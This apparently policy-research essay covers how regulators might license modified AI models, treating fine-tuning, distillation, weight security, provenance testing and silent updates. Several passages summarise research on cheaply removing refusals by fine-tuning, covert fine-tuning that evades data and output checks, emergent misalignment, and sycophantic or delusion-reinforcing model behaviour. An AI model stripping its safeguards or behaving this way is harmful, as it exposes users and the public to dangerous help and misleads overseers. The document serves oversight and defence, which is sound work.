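Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

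Fine-tuning on a very small set of harmful examples removed most of both models' refusals, including refusals of requests unlike those in the set. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cost less than a dollar. Commonly used harmless training sets also weakened the refusals, though by less. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have partly erased the effects of earlier safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse. They imagine a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students and relies on the original safeguards, unaware that the fine-tuning has damaged them.

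Both models are now obsolete, so the results are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would weaken a current model's safeguards. Later work found that fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior outside the subject of the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers had picked questions that brought out the effect, so the rate in ordinary conversation would be lower. The effect disappeared when they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. *Nature* published a version of the study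 in January 2026.

A review of a modified model would therefore have to cover much more than the modifier's intended task. The tax company would need to test how its model responds to questions about explosives, and it may not have anyone who can run those tests.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's computers

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training data, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. The developer can inspect the data, refuse the job, test the new version before serving it, keep its classifiers running alongside it, and cut off a customer who misuses it.

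Inspecting the data isn't enough. Qi and colleagues removed both models' refusals with a small dataset that contained nothing explicitly toxic. Williams and colleagues cite a later experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to secretly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, evading checks on both the data and the model's answers. Developers may have better defences by now, but an authority should still require them to inspect the data and to test the modified model with a broad set of requests that customers can't see in advance.

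A licence could treat the fine-tuning service as part of the approved configuration and make the developer responsible for every version it serves. This would spare the authority from reviewing thousands of customers. European law may already lead to something similar. The European Commission says in a footnote to its guidelines on general-purpose models that it decides case by case whether the provider or the customer has modified a model, and that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the provider counts as the modifier, its duties cover the fine-tuned version too.

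The developer would then have good reason to be strict. Williams and colleagues warn that the developer might forbid useful modifications altogether, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it was monitoring them. A rule that made it liable for every customer's mistake would probably make both practices common. The authority could reduce this pressure by accepting a set of tests in advance and treating a developer that ran them properly as having done its duty.

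### Fine-tuning published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, inspect the data others use to train the model further, or refuse a training job, so it has to prepare before release for other people's modifications.

Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers simulated a malicious modifier by retraining the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be under its "High" danger level in both areas. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that the release wouldn't advance the state of the art much.

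However, the company that ran the test also wanted to release the model, and it could use only the methods and data it had at the time. Someone modifying the model two years later may have better ones. According to Williams and colleagues, a study by Davidson and others examined techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or having it choose among several answers. Most improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If those gains are comparable with Anthropic's measure of effective compute, many of them would have exceeded the sixfold safety margin in its 2023 policy.

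Developers can also make dangerous skills harder to restore. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about that subject, far more than earlier defences had, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The method would also be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because a model that can't write and analyse software is of little use to programmers.

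An authority should probably assess an open-weight release as if the model had no refusal training, because some people who modify the model will remove it, and nobody can make them run a classifier. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough without refusal training or a classifier, with a margin for later improvements. The authority would usually have to refuse permission to publish the weights of a model with seriously dangerous abilities.

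### Duties for the developer, the modifier or both

Williams and colleagues want governments to start with guidance for both groups and binding duties on original developers. These companies are few and well funded, and they know their models best. The table shows how six duties proposed for these companies would work with each of the two kinds of access.

| Duty on the original developer | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
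|---|---|---|
| Vet people who want to modify the model | Can refuse access | First recipients can pass copies on |
| Watch for dangerous training data | Can inspect it, but may miss disguised data | Can't see it |
| Cap the computation used for fine-tuning | Easy to enforce | Unenforceable |
| Allow a safety margin for modifications | Can adjust it later | Must get it right before release |
| Forbid risky modifications in the licence terms | Can cut off access | Must find the modifier and go to court |
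| Share information about risks and limits | Helps honest customers | Helps honest modifiers |

If the law covered only original developers, a company could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that it wasn't allowed to do itself. Williams and colleagues therefore expect that some modifiers will eventually need their own duties, and they sketch a test for which ones. The original model must already be regulated. The modifier must also either have "intentionally or knowingly" made significant changes to the model's safeguards or have some other reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such a reason could be that the developer warned against that kind of modification, or that the modified model does much better at tasks used in high-risk fields.

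A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe for its stated use. Modifiers who met the test would have to register with the authority and show either that the original safety case still held or that they had added measures to control the risk. Similarly, makers of generic drugs have to show that their drug is equivalent to the original, instead of repeating all the research.

A rule that covers only knowing changes to a model's safeguards would miss accidental ones. A company that fine-tunes an AI tutor on harmless data could damage its refusals without knowing it, and may have no reason to suspect a problem. An authority could close much of this gap by requiring anyone who offers a modified version of a regulated model to the public to run a standard automated test of its safeguards. The original developer could supply the test, and a hobbyist could run it in an evening. After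 that, they could hardly claim not to know the result.

Williams and colleagues propose that governments look for evidence of harm from modified models before placing duties on modifiers. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a court can compensate the people harmed, as with errors in a tax chatbot, but much less reasonable for help with biological weapons, where the first verified case could be a catastrophe.

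### The European Commission's one-third criterion

The European Commission already treats a party that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is a rough measure of whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight and token, which gives:

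6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Another company would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion more tokens to reach it. Training on 100 million tokens, which is plenty for many specialised tasks, would take 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model. The second figure is about 63 times lower than the true threshold in the example, so a company planning a large modification has a reason to find out the original model's compute. The small fine-tuning job would still be below the substitute threshold by a factor of nearly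 800.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more computation on a bigger model, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It admits that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and then have to document only the modification and its new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines also require the modifier to notify the Commission, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the modified model. The Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties with fines since August 2026.

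Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes risk. Qi and colleagues spent less than a dollar removing a model's refusals, while a company could train a model on trillions of tokens of Finnish and Estonian without making it noticeably more dangerous. New scaffolds need no training. The Commission's FAQ describes the exception specifically as using more than a third of the compute, and a small company would naturally rely on that, even though the Commission could reply that the figure is only indicative and that a modification that changes systemic risk might still count even if it uses little compute.

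Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider measuring the change in behaviour directly. A tester could compare the original and modified models' overall capabilities or their individual answers. The study also considers indirect measures such as computation and data. The Commission's research centre published it as external work, and the European Commission (2025) says that the series of reports it belongs to informed the guidelines. Direct measurement would catch a modification that took little computation but removed refusals, provided the tests included harmful requests. But someone would have to test each modified model, and a large difference in answers might reflect only a new writing style.

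A modifier can also change a system's legal position without altering the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a system designed for an ordinary use may enter a stricter risk class when someone repurposes it for a high-risk use, and that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. For example, an employer might start using a general office assistant to rank job applicants, a change that no compute threshold would detect.

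The one-third criterion works tolerably for deciding who must describe new training data, but it would be a poor trigger for a safety review because it would miss modifications that use little compute, which an authority has most reason to worry about.

### What the documentation leaves out

A supplemental type certificate includes the original type certificate, so a reviewer can see what the modifier started from. People who modify open-weight models usually start from a model card, the developer's description of the model. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 included safety-specific fields, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy.

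Many of the safety sections gave only general warnings, for example that the model might produce harmful content, and didn't describe how anyone had tested it. More popular models didn't have fuller documentation. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's outputs. Without that information, someone who fine-tunes the model can't tell where its refusals came from, let alone predict how further training will change them.

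Use policies are also hard to enforce. About 61% of the 500 models came with permissive licences, which give everyone broad rights to use and alter them. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence can override a separate policy that forbids certain uses. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a user could find only by following a link, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights. Even a developer with a sound legal claim often couldn't discover the breach.

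European law requires less documentation from many open-weight developers than from their closed competitors. If a model has a free and open-source licence and poses no systemic risk, its provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation for authorities or the information for companies that build on the model. The Commission allows such licences to include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. According to Chae and colleagues, traditional open-source licences can't include these restrictions because the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids discrimination between fields of use.

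Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would name the models a new one derives from, explain where its safety training came from, and report tests of its behavior. An authority could require this card from anyone who registers a modified model. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to register, but may not hide the change. Uploaders often put "uncensored" in a model's name to attract downloads, so an authority could find many of these models with a simple search.

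## Keeping track of copies and derived models

A nuclear regulator knows where its reactors are because each one stays at the address on its licence, and the operator has to account for the fuel. In 2000 the owner of Millstone Unit 1, a closed reactor in Connecticut, found it couldn't account for two used fuel rods. The NRC fined the owner $288,000 in 2002, although the rods had most likely gone to a licensed waste site years earlier. Aircraft move, but each has a serial number, and the FAA's register lists its owner.

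These systems work because an object can only be in one place, so a stolen fuel rod leaves an empty slot in the storage pool. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft.

### Four ways a model multiplies

Developers make many of the copies themselves or let partners make them. Since November 2025, customers have been able to buy Anthropic's Claude models through Microsoft's cloud service as well as Amazon's and Google's. Amazon says in its documentation that it copies each supplier's model into accounts that the supplier can't access, so Anthropic doesn't directly control every copy of Claude. But these are well-known companies with contracts, and an authority could license each of them or hold Anthropic responsible for them. The number of running copies changes whenever a cloud company starts or stops a server, so a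 register should list the companies and data centres that hold the weights instead of counting copies.

When a model leaks, people its developer never approved can get copies. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered it to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. By 3 March someone had posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. An authority could have held Meta and its approved researchers to a licence, but not the anonymous people who downloaded the files. Developers can mark the copies they hand out, which may identify the source of a leak but doesn't recover the leaked files. When an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a quantised model in January 2024, the company's chief executive confirmed its origin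 and said it was watermarked.

A developer that releases a model openly gives copies away. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under terms that let anyone alter it, sell it or train other models on its outputs. About a week later, the head of Hugging Face counted more than 500 derived models on the platform, with 2.5 million downloads between them. An authority could easily have enforced a licence only against DeepSeek, before it published the weights, and only a Chinese authority was well placed to do so.

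Distillation transfers abilities without copying any file. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, but it published no figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

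Anthropic soon reported larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It attributed another 23 million to Moonshot, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Some of these came from Moonshot's own customers, whose questions it had secretly passed to Claude.

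A licence could oblige Anthropic to look for such campaigns, but it would be hard to enforce a licence against the accused companies, which are in China and reached Claude through resellers and false accounts. Anthropic also alleged that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need a Claude account.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, and outsiders can't check its logs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the claims. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. But their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies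 Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only on 29 September 2025. Large-scale distillation very probably happened, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it contributed to any particular model.

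### Securing the weights

An authority could make protection against theft a condition of the licence. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
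|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Days of work and $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | Weeks of work and $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months and $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | A hundred people, a year and $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years and $1 billion |

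RAND expected that reaching SL5 would take years of further investment and probably government help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to stop most non-state attackers, but the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. This is close to SL3, though somewhat weaker against insiders. Developers disclose too little about their defences for outsiders to confirm that they meet any level, so an authority would have to inspect those defences, including those of the cloud services that hold copies.

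Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabyte per second it takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing the transfer.

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to explain in their risk frameworks how they secure unpublished weights. The bill doesn't name a security level, but the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and could presumably specify a level. Every frontier developer would have to report unauthorised access to its weights.

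None of this stops distillation, because the distiller uses the service much as a paying customer does. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged distillation, each account would have sent about 850 requests a day, which a busy programming agent can also send. Anthropic therefore looks for similar prompts that arrive tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. A licensing authority should be wary of this, because some suspects will be innocent customers, who would unknowingly receive worse answers than the approved model gives.

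### Testing whether one model descends from another

An authority can check whether an unlabelled model derives from a known one by comparing their weights. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model's weights remain similar to its parent's. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A second version of their test could also show which parts Meta had kept when it cut Llama 3.1 down to a smaller model.

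These tests need both sets of weights, which a company accused of theft may refuse to provide. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares the models' answers instead. In trials on more than 600 models, all with 4 billion weights or fewer, it found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 5 to 10% of the models it flagged were not derived.

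The share of false accusations would be much higher in a search of a public platform, where few models descend from any particular parent. Suppose 100 of a platform's 100,000 models descend from the parent in question, and a test finds 85 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,084 models, and fewer than one in twelve would be true descendants. An authority could use such a test to decide which models to investigate, but not as grounds for ordering a shutdown.

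Even people who have the weights may disagree about whether one model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied having built its model on another company's, and no authority was responsible for settling the dispute. A correlation like this means little until someone has measured how often unrelated models score as high.

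Distilled models are even harder to trace, because the new network can start from its own random weights, in which case comparing weights won't link it to the original. To make distillation detectable, a developer can watermark its model's answers by slightly favouring certain words in a secret pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. They could detect these traces with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A distiller could weaken the traces by having another model reword the answers before training on them.

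A model can also derive from several others. The agencies' advisory lists more than a dozen models from four American developers as sources for Moonshot's work. If a register allowed only one parent per model, its entry for such a model would be wrong from the start.

### Controlling the hardware

Every copy of a model needs chips to run on, which can be counted like fuel rods, but one copy needs only a few. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough memory to hold them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

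Running a model for millions of people takes a lot of hardware, so an authority could require cloud companies to find out which models their largest customers run. Some chips can also keep weights encrypted until they have checked that the surrounding hardware and software are approved. A thief who took only the encrypted file couldn't run the model elsewhere, but this doesn't protect weights the developer has published.

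Export controls limit which countries can buy the chips, but not what anyone runs on chips already sold. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) suggested in November that Congress might tighten the controls before the end of the year. Lau and colleagues describe a push to do so through the annual defence bill, and allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had helped supply restricted chips to China. Anthropic argues that export controls would slow large-scale distillation because it too needs advanced chips.

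### Who an emergency order would bind

Section 8(d) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would extend an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce against a dangerous model to other models in two ways, unless the order provides otherwise.

The order would apply to any model made by changing the named model's weights. The bill's examples include fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning (removing some weights) and merging (combining the weights with another model's). The order would also cover any model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer). This second rule covers only models developed after the developer has received the order.

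The list of people the order binds is much shorter: the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts with them in the activity it restricts. The wording resembles the federal rule on court injunctions, which generally don't bind independent outsiders. The order could therefore apply to a model without binding the person who holds it.

| Who has the model | Does the order apply to the model? | Is the holder bound? |
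|---|---|---|
| Cloud company serving it for the developer | Yes | Probably, once it knows of the order |
| Customer with a fine-tuned version on the developer's computers | Yes | The developer is, and can switch it off |
| Stranger who downloaded the published weights | Yes | No, unless acting with the developer |
| Thief | Yes | No, unless acting with the developer |
| Rival that distilled the model before the order | No | No |
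| Rival that distils it after the order | Yes, if the outputs were a substantial part of the training | No, unless acting with the developer |
| The developer, with a smaller model it distilled earlier | Not automatically | Yes, but only for models the order covers |

Under the bill, the Secretary could issue separate orders to the holders who aren't bound only if they are frontier developers, meaning they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Someone who only runs a downloaded copy doesn't qualify, because they haven't trained a model. A company that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold might qualify, because the bill counts the original training run. A rival that distils a model probably wouldn't, because nothing in the bill adds the source model's computation to that of the new one. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations,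 about a seventeenth of the threshold.

The same limit could protect a developer's own small models. AI companies routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones. If one of these existed before the order and was below the threshold, the Secretary probably couldn't name it, even if it had inherited the dangerous ability.

The phrase "in substantial part" would also cause disputes. If the exchanges attributed to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. That is 2% of a training run of 15 trillion tokens, but it could be most of the data used afterwards to teach a model programming. A court could reasonably call the data substantial or not, depending on which stage of training it looked at.

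The rival AI Kill Switch Act would cover even fewer holders. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so the Act would not cover someone who gives away a leaked model and earns nothing from it.

Congress could close part of the gap by applying a model's suspension to any company that knowingly hosts or serves it on a large scale. That would cover cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face, which are easy to find and have staff who can act on a notice. It would not cover copies on private drives, which the government could find only through very intrusive searches.

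### How long a lead lasts

Even if nobody steals or leaks a model, others soon publish one that is about as good. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of capabilities. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model Google had released five months earlier. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months.

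The lag is probably longer for some of the abilities an authority would care about most. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often use open models through outside companies that may run the models badly.

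Epoch's figure also doesn't show how long a lead would last without copying. If Chinese developers distilled American models on the scale alleged, distillation accounts for some of their speed, and better defences against it might lengthen the lag.

The American AI Security Act's review could take 60 days, or about half of an average lead. An authority that then kept a closed model's dangerous abilities from the public would typically delay general access to them by less than a year, unless it could also stop other developers from publishing comparable models. The delay could still be useful if people spent it fixing the weaknesses such a model could exploit. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases,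 at roughly $1,000 each.

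## Checking that the model in service is the approved one

The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, where they can compare a pump with the documents that describe it. People who use a served AI model see only its answers. An authority that had approved a particular configuration would need a way to check whether it was still the one in use.

### What can change behind one name

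A silent update is an unannounced change to a deployed model or its settings that leaves the product's name the same. The developer may train the weights further or replace them with those of a smaller, distilled model. It may edit the system prompt, adjust a classifier, or change the rules a router uses to pick a model for each request. It may also lower the numerical precision to save money.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, add several causes in the hardware and serving software. A different type of chip can alter the answers, and so can a new compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The paper also cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. In May, one such edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide"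 in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

A model's weights stay the same until somebody replaces them, so such changes don't come from wear, as a valve's do, even though people often call them drift. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's test scores over several months and found notable shifts from March to April and from June to July, with stable results in between, which suggests separate updates.

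Answers also vary when nothing has changed, because the software usually picks each token at random from those to which the model assigns a high probability. A tester must distinguish a real change from this random variation, then find out whether anyone intended the change.

### Changed habits and lost abilities

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers used dated snapshots that OpenAI offered to programmers, so they already knew the versions differed and were measuring by how much. In one task, they gave the models 500 primes and 500 composite numbers and asked them to reason step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

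The June version of GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction to reason. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Half of them were composite, so it scored about 50%.

The study's first version tested only primes, and Fortune (2023) reported the much larger fall it found, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, then tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they argued that the model's behavior had changed but that it hadn't lost an ability. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the March version scored far higher on a test made up only of primes. Even when the March version listed the divisors it needed to try, it usually didn't try them.

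The later results on a mix of primes and composites don't fully fit this explanation, because a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%, not 84%. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. More than four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the March version could have spotted these easy ones and guessed the rest.

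A licensing authority would have to watch for changes in both a model's abilities and its habits. A model that loses the habit of refusing dangerous requests becomes less safe even if its abilities stay the same. A model may also score lower on a dangerous skill without having lost it, so the authority should try again to elicit the skill before relaxing a licensing condition.

### Updates and faults that reached users

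OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable for the flattering version that the company withdrew in April 2025. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

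Within a week, people who chose "GPT-4o" had used the old version, the new one, the new one with a different prompt, and the old one again. An authority that tested the service once a month could have missed all of these changes.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its automated tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

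Outsiders found a change in GPT-5 later that year. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in conversations of 20 turns. They accessed GPT-5 as "gpt-5-chat-latest" through an API, a connection that lets other programs use a model. The API belonged to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various developers' models. They compared their results from early October 2025 with another project's from mid-August. Both projects had used the same 14 scenarios and the same model name.

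In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour (such as reinforcing a delusion) as helpful behaviour (such as suggesting outside support). By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in testing methods probably doesn't explain the reversal. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, though, and programmers can tell from the word "latest" that the model may change.

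Kirgis and colleagues also found that tests through the API did not reliably show how a model behaved on the website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. An authority would need to test the product that people use, which is laborious. Research assistants in the study had to copy the website's messages by hand, and outsiders have no practical way to run large tests of the router that moves sensitive conversations to other models.

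Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three unintended changes. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using the programming tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler fault sometimes dropped the most probable next token. The compiler fault appeared after engineers corrected a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic and removed an older workaround that had hidden the fault.

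A hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the company didn't start investigating until late in the month. On Amazon's service, the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a tester there would have been even less likely to notice.

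### How an outside test works

A tester who can't see a model's weights can still compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* by sending the same prompts to both, several times each. Their main trials used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia. They collected 250 answers from each, an average of ten per prompt, and cut each answer off at 50 tokens.

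They then counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token. If both sides use the same model, a served answer should resemble the trusted answers about as much as the trusted answers resemble one another. To find out how large a gap in similarity chance could produce, a tester can pool all the answers, split them at random and recalculate the gap, repeating this many times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the two sides differ at the 5% significance level.

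At this sample size, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantised and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning on programming examples more than half the time, although the test prompts were unrelated to programming.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been. The test couldn't show why, though quantisation or a settings error may have been the cause. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. He disclosed the connection, and the team didn't share its results with any of the companies before publication.

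*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't. Of 24 services from three resellers, 11 failed a check that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The audit shows that customers can pay for an approved model and get something else, though it is little evidence of how often a licensed developer would cheat.

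Newer tests are cheaper or harder to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among answers from a trusted copy, typically 100 of them according to *DiFR* (2025). If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. With randomness set to its minimum, even a tiny change in the weights can then change which token the model outputs. They tried this on 131 services and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. Some services also return the probability of each token, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses to detect a single step of fine-tuning.

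A test this sensitive could raise an alarm over a new chip that doesn't affect safety. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for legitimate differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. It searches for the few out-of-place answers that appear when a provider secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model.

Anyone can download Llama's weights to make a trusted copy. For a closed model, outsiders can only compare today's answers with earlier ones, and they can't tell whether the earlier ones came from the approved version. If the developer kept a copy of the approved version to measure gradual drift, the authority could also require the developer to run it on a separate server for outside testers.

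### How many prompts a test needs

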